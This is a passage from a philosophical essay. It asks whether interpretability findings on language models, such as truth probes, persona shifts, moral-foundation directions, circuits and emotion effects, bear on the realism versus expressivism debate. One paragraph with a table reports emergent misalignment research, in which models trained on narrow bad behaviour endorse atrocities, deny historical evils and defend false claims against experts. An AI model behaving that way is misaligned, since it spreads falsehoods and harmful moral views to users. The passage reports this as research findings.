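| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
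| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information |

For the ethical type, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test cases. The user's message describes an action, and the assistant replies either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The researchers trained a probe on one type at a time, using activations from the middle of Llama-3.3-70B, and then tested it on the others. They measured success by how often a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and also worked well on the other four.

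The probes probably weren't just responding to particular words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for an earlier set of factual probes by trying to predict truth from the wording alone. Classifiers that saw only words and short phrases did little better than chance on most of the sets of statements. One trained on statements about which number is larger scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, while the probes on activations scored 0.97. The check didn't cover moral verdicts, but it makes it less likely that probes in general rely on a few telltale words.

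Ruth and Quentin would both have predicted the transfer. Ruth thinks that "This is wrong" states a belief about the action, just as "Water boils at 100°C" states a belief about water, so a network with a general way of representing truth should use it for both. Quentin, as a minimalist, thinks that "true" works the same way whatever a sentence is about. People agree with moral sentences, contradict them and argue from them as they do with factual ones, and a network that learned to track all this would probably not need a separate direction for morality. Minimalism isn't a theory of neural networks, so it doesn't strictly imply a shared direction, but it does give reason to expect one.

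The fictional statements make it especially hard to use this result as evidence for realism. Frodo did not carry anything to Mordor, because neither he nor Mordor exists. If the same probe works on geometry, boiling water and Frodo, then whatever it detects can be present in sentences that don't describe anything real. It could be detecting that a statement is the right thing to say on the subject. Error theorists can therefore accept the result too.

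The ethical set also counts a verdict as true if it matches what people generally recognise as ethical. Suppose researchers trained a network entirely on text from a society that took slavery for granted. A truth probe would presumably classify "Owning slaves is not wrong" as true. Ruth and Quentin would both say that the sentence is false and that the network had learned what the society accepted. To find out whether a probe detects moral truth or moral acceptance, researchers would need moral truths that the writers of the training text mostly rejected, and it is hard to agree on a list of those.

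The transfer adds little to the evidence against Ayer. He might have predicted that it would fail, since an emotivist could reasonably expect a network to treat moral sentences more like cheers and groans. But the way people talk about moral truth was already awkward for his view, and the network learned from people who talk that way.

After removing the shared directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues found further directions that separated true from false moral verdicts but did hardly better than chance on other statements. Quentin might find this more encouraging, and he could suggest that these directions have something to do with attitudes. However, the other types of statement also had their own directions, and nobody thinks that "A triangle has three sides" expresses a special attitude towards triangles.

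It is also unclear whether the model uses the shared direction to reach its verdicts. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along that direction, the model got slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, whereas pushing along most of the private directions made it slightly better. They tested only factual questions, so we don't know what a similar push would do to its answers about juries.

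### When truth probes fail

If the factual probes had failed on moral verdicts, that would not have supported Quentin's view either, because they also fail on many sentences that everyone regards as factual. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked when a sentence contained "not" or combined two such facts. But it did much worse on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did badly on sums with two or three. The probes failed on these factual sentences because they are harder, and moral questions can be hard too, so a probe could fail on them for the same reason.

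The results also depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for cities got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, the kind of failure Levinstein and Herrmann had found in earlier probes. Activations in those layers mostly encode whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, mixed with whether it is true. The two signals are separate by the middle layers. A researcher who tried a probe on "Cruelty is wrong" and "Cruelty is not wrong" in an early layer might therefore get contradictory results about morality that were really caused by the word "not".

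When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" in front of a sentence about cities, the truth direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the instruction. Probes trained without it sometimes did much worse as a result. So if one team asks a model whether "Cruelty is wrong" is correct, and another only shows it "Paris is in France", they might find two truth directions because they used two prompts.

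Other evidence suggests that probes can be quite general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on questions from the same exams. Both sets of results fit Ying and colleagues' conclusion that a network contains directions with many degrees of generality. A probe that fails to transfer may have found a narrow direction even though a broader one exists.

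Most of these probes can only sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category, "neither", for statements about cities, medicines and words they had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about these, yet the usual probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false. A probe trained on all three categories did better across 16 models. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites, so a statement can lack the signal for truth without having the signal for falsehood.

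Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "neither" for statements where the model's training has given it too little support for either the statement or its negation. Ayer meant something different when he said that moral sentences were neither true nor false. "Cruelty is wrong" has enormous support in ordinary text, so the probe would presumably classify it as true, and Quentin would expect that as much as Ruth. "Eating lobsters is wrong" might come out as neither, but so might a disputed claim about whether lobsters feel pain. The experiment used statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean, and nobody seems to have tried the probe on moral ones.

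Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more general doubt in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their work. They argue that, for conceptual reasons, existing probes are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. They think arguments that models cannot have beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake, and that whether models have them is largely an empirical question. They point out that a system often has to track the truth to achieve some other goal.

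That is plausible for Paris, because representing where Paris is helps a network predict the text of train timetables, weather reports and novels. It is less clear what a network needs to represent to predict moral talk. To predict how people will react to a theft, it has to represent what they think about theft, whether or not they are right.

### Liberal and conservative personas

Most of the cases so far, such as lying to a jury, are uncontroversial. Disputed cases might seem more promising, because a model has to take somebody's side. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examines what happens to truth and morality probes when a model does this.

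The researchers trained morality probes on thousands of pairs of ordinary actions, one acceptable and one not. In one pair, someone either truthfully tells a supervisor that they are too sick to work or lies about being sick to get out of a shift. The researchers trained separate truth probes on statements drawn from Wikipedia. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was given no persona during either training. They then told it to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, without retraining the probes.

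On ordinary actions, such as lying to get out of a shift, which conservatives and liberals judge alike, the morality probes were about 99% accurate without a persona and stayed highly accurate with a conservative or liberal one. The researchers then tried 300 actions on disputed topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, half of which they expected liberals to endorse and half conservatives. Each of the three kinds of morality probe gave the probability that an action was acceptable. For the conservative half, the median probability was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. The sentences and the probes were the same under both personas, so the network must have been representing the sentences differently.

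Quentin and Ruth can both explain this result. Quentin can say that the personas come with different attitudes, and that the probe is detecting what each of them approves of. One might think that pretending to be a Republican shouldn't change a stored list of moral facts, but Ruth thinks that liberals and conservatives have different beliefs about those facts, so she would also expect a network that imitates both to represent gun ownership differently in each case.

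The truth probes support her reply, because their outputs also shifted with the persona. The researchers used 360 disputed factual statements, such as that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. The probes gave conservative claims lower probabilities of being true under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, and gave liberal claims probabilities well below 50% under the conservative persona. Whether massive fraud occurred is clearly a factual question, so if a persona can change how the network represents the answer, a change in how it represents abortion doesn't show that judgements about abortion are attitudes.

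Quentin could point out that the moral shifts were clearer than the factual ones. Many conservative factual claims stayed on the false side even under the conservative persona, and the model itself rarely denied climate change when playing a conservative. Perhaps attitudes are easier to put on than beliefs. But a realist can explain the difference by the amount of evidence on each question. The training text contains a lot of evidence that the climate is changing, and nothing that settles the abortion debate for everyone.

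The personas also changed how the network related politics to value. Kozlowski and colleagues measured where 9,493 common words fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". Without a persona, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the pattern reversed and was about equally strong. An expressivist could read this as people approving of whatever their own side likes, but people also come to believe good things about their own side, which would produce the same correlation.

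The experiment leaves some doubt about what changed. Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply, where they note that personas have the largest effect. The network may already be preparing an answer in character at that point, so the probe could be detecting that a conservative is about to approve of an action rather than how the network represents the action itself.

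Sturgeon and colleagues found much less change when they read the activations at the end of the statement instead. They gave models claims that a historical character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. A model told to play Darwin talked like him, but a truth probe found little change in how it represented such claims. The results may differ from those of the political experiment because of where they read the activations. The subject may also matter, since physicists settled the question of the aether long ago, while the question about gun ownership remains unsettled.

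Training could change the models more deeply than prompts did. The researchers first trained a model to imitate a character's answers. They also tried a more thorough method that added training on the character's values and reflections on itself. They compared both methods with emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned some narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The truth score is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim after being told many experts disagreed.

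| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Learning a character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

For emergent misalignment, the rise in the table is for claims about historical evils. Some denied that atrocities had happened, and others endorsed prominent people who had committed them. The denials are factual claims, but the endorsements are presumably at least partly moral. The probe was trained only on ordinary true and false statements, yet it registered a shift towards truth for both kinds of claim. Ruth can say that the model's training gave it false beliefs about history and morality. Quentin can say that it gave the model false beliefs about history, along with vile attitudes that he also calls beliefs.

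Both descriptions fit because the probe detects only that praise for a murderer has moved closer to the statements the model treats as true, and not what that movement depended on inside the network. The model's representation of what the murderer did might have changed, or it might have stayed the same while the model stopped disapproving.

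## Whether a model's mechanisms could show what moral words depend on

Ruth and Quentin disagree about what explains the meaning of "wrong". Researchers can increasingly explain why a network produces a particular word by removing part of its activity, or copying activity from one prompt into another, and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose they traced every step by which a model completes "Tormenting cats is" with "wrong". The completion might depend on features of the act, such as the pain it causes, or on speakers' attitudes towards such acts, or only on patterns in talk, such as which words usually follow "tormenting".

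The first result doesn't clearly support Ruth, nor does the second clearly support Quentin. The tests that Dreier and Simpson proposed depend on whether wrongness itself has to come into the explanation of moral meaning, and pain isn't obviously wrongness. Quentin disapproves of tormenting cats because it hurts them, so he too would expect a network that learned from people like him to use information about pain. A reductive realist who thinks that wrongness just is causing pain would say that the mechanism does involve wrongness, but she would be describing the same mechanism that Quentin expects.

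### Features of acts

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into a few categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for these five in 14 models. To get a direction for each category, the researchers averaged a model's activations on about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. In all seven models without post-training, every direction separated texts about its own concern from texts about social conventions. The gaps at the best layer were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a good deal.

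Pushing a model's activations along one of these directions also changed its answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, the relevant score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the push. In one Llama model, the researchers found finer features within the care category, some responding to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

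The models' moral answers seem to depend partly on the kind of act being judged. That counts against the idea that they only match words, but it doesn't favor Ruth's view or Quentin's, because both need to distinguish a betrayal from a blasphemy before they can judge either.

The moral categories may also have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, added liberty to the five categories and trained a separate probe for each on OLMo-2 1B, a small model, using 32 pairs of sentences per probe. Each pair had one sentence with moral content and one matched neutral sentence. The cosine between two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.26 among the six moral directions and 0.013 among six non-moral directions found in the same way. The moral categories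 are therefore distinct in the network, but their directions overlap about 20 times as much as the non-moral ones.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the non-moral concepts were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, so one would expect them to have more in common than tense and topic do. Six related concepts, such as six sports or six kinds of illness, would have made a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson raises another worry that matters more to Quentin. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, so the overlap might come from emotion rather than morality. Finding out would require comparing the moral probes with several probes for emotional but non-moral text, which the study didn't do.

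*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* has some evidence, for its own scenarios, against the simplest emotional explanation, which is that all the moral sentences sound negative. Software that rates the tone of text scored the loyalty scenarios as more positive than the ones about social conventions, and the authority scenarios as more negative. But a sentence's tone can differ from the reaction it provokes. A sentence about a soldier happily toasting the enemy's victory has a cheerful tone but may still make readers angry.

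### One mechanism for theft and bad manners

None of this shows which parts of a network produce a moral verdict, or whether those parts are specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this directly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", the parts that produce the answer might be responding to the moral content, to somebody's conduct being judged, or just to the word "morally".

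To distinguish these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's evidence, and in a third group nobody's conduct was at issue. Five people checked the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs remained. The researchers showed each pair to 14 models, with and without "morally" at the end.

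They concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they had already picked out the ten heads that seemed most important for moral answers. These heads were about as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing their output reduced the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair was about a theft or a rude remark. Without the word "morally", the heads even had the same share for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person.

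Some of the models' apparent moral mechanisms did depend on patterns in talk. Liga and colleagues also found finer-grained features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these responded to the word "morally". Yet the models also distinguished which standard was at stake. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the direction that carried this information weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11%.

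Quentin might like a general mechanism for sorting things into better and worse, since it sounds like favouring and disfavouring. But many realists would also expect a network to reuse its machinery across morality, prudence and evidence, because they think all three give people reasons and that there are facts about what those reasons support.

### Emotions and verdicts

If moral judgements express disapproval, one might expect emotion to affect them. The reversed judgements in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* support Quentin less strongly than they first appear to, because of how the experiment worked.

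The researchers added an emotion to a first-person description, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and asked models to rate how acceptable the conduct was from 1 to 7. One set of 1,008 descriptions came in groups of four, each with two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers counted a judgement as reversed if the unreasonable claims in a group got higher ratings than the reasonable ones. When the added emotion was negative, this happened in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3-Flash.

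The emotions belonged to the person describing the act, not to whoever was judging it, so the models may have used them as information about that person. Remorse led the models to judge conduct more acceptable and relief led them to judge it less acceptable, even though remorse is the unpleasant emotion. Someone who hears that a father felt relieved when he cut his daughter off from the internet learns something about the father and can take it into account without feeling anything.

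The researchers also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original descriptions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Four people are too few to establish much, but their ratings didn't follow the models' pattern. If the pattern reflected how "acceptable" works in English, we would expect English speakers to show it too.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, using emotional text unrelated to the act being judged. They began the model's instructions with a short story about, say, a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Then they asked the model to judge 500 everyday actions, with "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong" as the possible answers. Unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" in Qwen3-4B by more than 20% on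 average compared with no story, and by more than 15% compared with a neutral one. They had no significant effect on GPT-4.1.

A foul smell has no bearing on whether an unrelated act is wrong, so Qwen3-4B's verdicts depended on something they shouldn't have. But GPT-4.1, a more capable model, uses moral words at least as well as Qwen3-4B, which suggests that this kind of influence is a weakness in some models and isn't necessary for using the words.

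Some of a model's representations of emotion also affect what it chooses. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud old people. The model chose an activity less often when they pushed the activations for it along the "hostile" direction, and more often when they used the "blissful" direction.

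This is closer to what Quentin means by disapproval, a state that regulates what someone does. But these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be a user's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent internal activity that tracked the Assistant's own emotional state, and they stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. And the experiment was about which activities the model prefers, not when it calls something wrong.

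### Why finding disapproval would not be enough

Suppose researchers found something very like disapproval in a model, and the model called an act wrong only when that state was active. Ruth could still say that "wrong" ascribes a property. Imagine a nervous man who calls a dog dangerous only when he is afraid of it. If a drug took away his fear, he would stop using the word. But "dangerous" still means likely to cause harm, and he can be mistaken about a dog that frightens him. His judgement is about the dog, even though his fear explains why he makes it. Ruth can say the same about disapproval and wrongness.

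If researchers found no emotion in the mechanism, Quentin wouldn't have to give up either. Gibbard's theory is based on plans, and people can plan unemotionally. A network could also have learned when people express disapproval without having any of its own, just as a script editor can tell which lines suit a furious character while staying calm.

### A word for fifty acts

Even complete knowledge of a model's mechanisms can leave open what moral words depend on, as a simplified case shows. On two islands, people use the word "vrop" for the same 50 of 100 familiar acts. East Islanders learned to call an act vrop if it causes someone pain, however they feel about the act. West Islanders say "vrop" to express disapproval, and they happen to disapprove of exactly the acts that cause pain.

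Suppose the two islands' writings match word for word. We train a network on each, with the same design and the same random starting numbers, and get two identical networks. If the eastern network uses information about pain to predict "vrop", so does the western one. A researcher who concluded from this that "vrop" means "painful" would be right about the East and wrong about the West. The networks might equally have learned to rely on signs that the writer was annoyed, and a researcher who inferred the word's meaning from that would be wrong about the East. With only 100 acts, the networks might have memorised the list. Which of these happens depends on what is easiest to learn from the text, which is the same on both islands.

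Now suppose fashions change on both islands, and people stop minding ten of the 50 acts, including tattooing and boxing, though all ten still hurt as much as ever. East Islanders still call all 50 acts vrop, but West Islanders now call only 40 vrop. New networks trained on each island's later writings will give different answers about the ten acts. We also learn that "vrop" doesn't just mean "painful" in the West.

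But this doesn't show that the western word expresses disapproval. A realist can say that it ascribes some other property, which West Islanders no longer believe tattooing has. A subjectivist, who takes "vrop" to report disapproval, also predicts that the number will fall from 50 to 40.

We could ask the West Islanders whether tattooing, which they disapproved of last year but no longer do, was vrop last year. If simple subjectivism is right, they should be willing to say that it was vrop then and isn't now. Realists and expressivists would expect them to say that it was never vrop and that they had been wrong. English speakers usually talk about "wrong" in the second way, which is a reason to reject simple subjectivism. But this doesn't help us decide between Ruth and Quentin. Streumer's more careful reductive realism, which ties the word to whoever is assessing the judgement, also predicts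 the second answer. Besides, we could learn all this by reading what the islanders wrote, without examining a network's internals.

Experimenting on the islanders themselves would not settle the matter either. We could give them a drug meant to dull disapproval without changing their beliefs, and see whether they still call things vrop, but Ruth and Quentin would disagree about whether any drug had worked that way. If the islanders stopped using the word, Ruth could say the drug had changed their beliefs about what is vrop. If they went on using it, Quentin could say the drug had removed the emotion from their disapproval but left the attitude that "vrop" expresses.

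### A model of the speaker

One could object that a language model isn't the right thing to examine. Ruth and Quentin are arguing about what people mean by "wrong", and a network could produce the same sentences as people do in a completely different way. A child and a pocket calculator both get 12 from 7 + 5, but examining the calculator's circuits wouldn't show how the child adds.

One could reply that the network may be a model of the people whose words it predicts. Sofroniew and colleagues compare it to an author writing about a character, and an author can understand jealousy without being jealous. If a network could predict everything people write about right and wrong by representing their attitudes, without representing any further belief that certain acts are wrong, that would be some evidence that attitudes are enough to explain moral talk.

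It is difficult to tell a representation of disapproval from a representation of the belief that something is wrong, because the two go together in most writers. Researchers would have to look at unusual writers, such as a burglar who writes that he knows stealing is wrong and doesn't care, or a woman who has left a strict church and still feels guilty about working on Sundays, though she no longer thinks it is wrong. A network that predicts both of them well presumably has to represent guilt and moral judgement separately. Ruth could cite this in support of her view, but Quentin has never claimed that every guilty feeling is a moral judgement. He could say that the woman's considered plans allow Sunday work and that her feelings haven't yet changed to match them.

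A good model can also work differently from the thing it models. A clockwork model of the solar system shows where the planets will be, but gears don't move the planets. Before drawing conclusions about people from a network's mechanism, we would need independent evidence that people work in a similar way. The emotion experiments hint at the opposite, since added emotions moved most of the models' ratings in a regular way but didn't do the same to human ratings.

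### What a model does when it calls something wrong

Some philosophers are more interested in the model's own moral speech. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas argues that language models have no moral beliefs and cannot track moral facts, because they manipulate symbols without any causal connection to what the symbols are about. On this account, a model that calls something unjust expresses a compressed average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas calls this "mechanical expressivism" and worries that people who rely on models for moral advice will lose touch with minority views, which the averaging treats as noise.

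The worry about minority views may be reasonable, but the argument for mechanical expressivism would also apply to claims that plainly state facts. A model trained on text has no more direct contact with Paris than with injustice, so by the same argument its statements about where Paris is would only express attitudes.

Dogkas insists that the model has no attitudes, so it is also odd to say that it expresses them. Ayer's bored guest shows his own boredom, but a model that reproduces other people's disapproval without feeling any is closer to quoting them. And if Ruth is right about people, the training text is full of moral beliefs, and the model reproduces a compressed version of those. The name "expressivism" fits only if expressivism is true of the people who wrote the text. Even then, a quasi-realist might not welcome the name, because Dogkas thinks that the model's realist-sounding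 grammar conceals what is going on, whereas Quentin thinks that there is nothing wrong with such grammar.

Shang Lu, who also wrote about minimalism and explanation, thinks future AI systems could challenge metaethics more than current ones do. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) agrees that current models have no ethics of their own and only apply what their designers and training have given them. One of Lu's reasons is that they produce moral judgements by predicting the next token. This isn't a strong reason, since predicting the next line of a calculation can require calculating. Lu's main argument is that an AI system would have its own ethics, whether or not it was conscious, if it could work out moral principles for itself, form intentions to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies.

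Lu argues that the usual theories would fit such a system badly. Emotivists and many other expressivists explain moral judgements by emotions or desires, which the system might not have. Cognitivists explain them by beliefs, which it might also lack, at least in the human sense. Lu points out that simply calling its moral sentences commands or assertions would not avoid the problem, because both theories rely on states of mind to explain what makes a sentence one or the other. Naturalist realists would also have trouble if they ground moral facts in human biology and social life.

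Ayer's theory does seem to need replacing for a system without feelings, but it is less clear that Gibbard's does. Lu requires the system to have moral intentions, explained as plan-like states that commit it to a course of action and needn't involve feelings. Gibbard explains moral judgement by almost the same kind of state, so a system that met Lu's conditions would already have what a plan-based expressivist needs. Cognitivists could make a similar point about belief if the system had states that responded to evidence and guided its actions.

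Expressivists would still have to decide whether such a system meant what we mean by "wrong". Suppose it called the same acts wrong as Quentin does and planned accordingly, but had never felt guilt or anger. It could share his judgement that cruelty is wrong if moral judgements are plans, but not if they essentially involve feelings like these.
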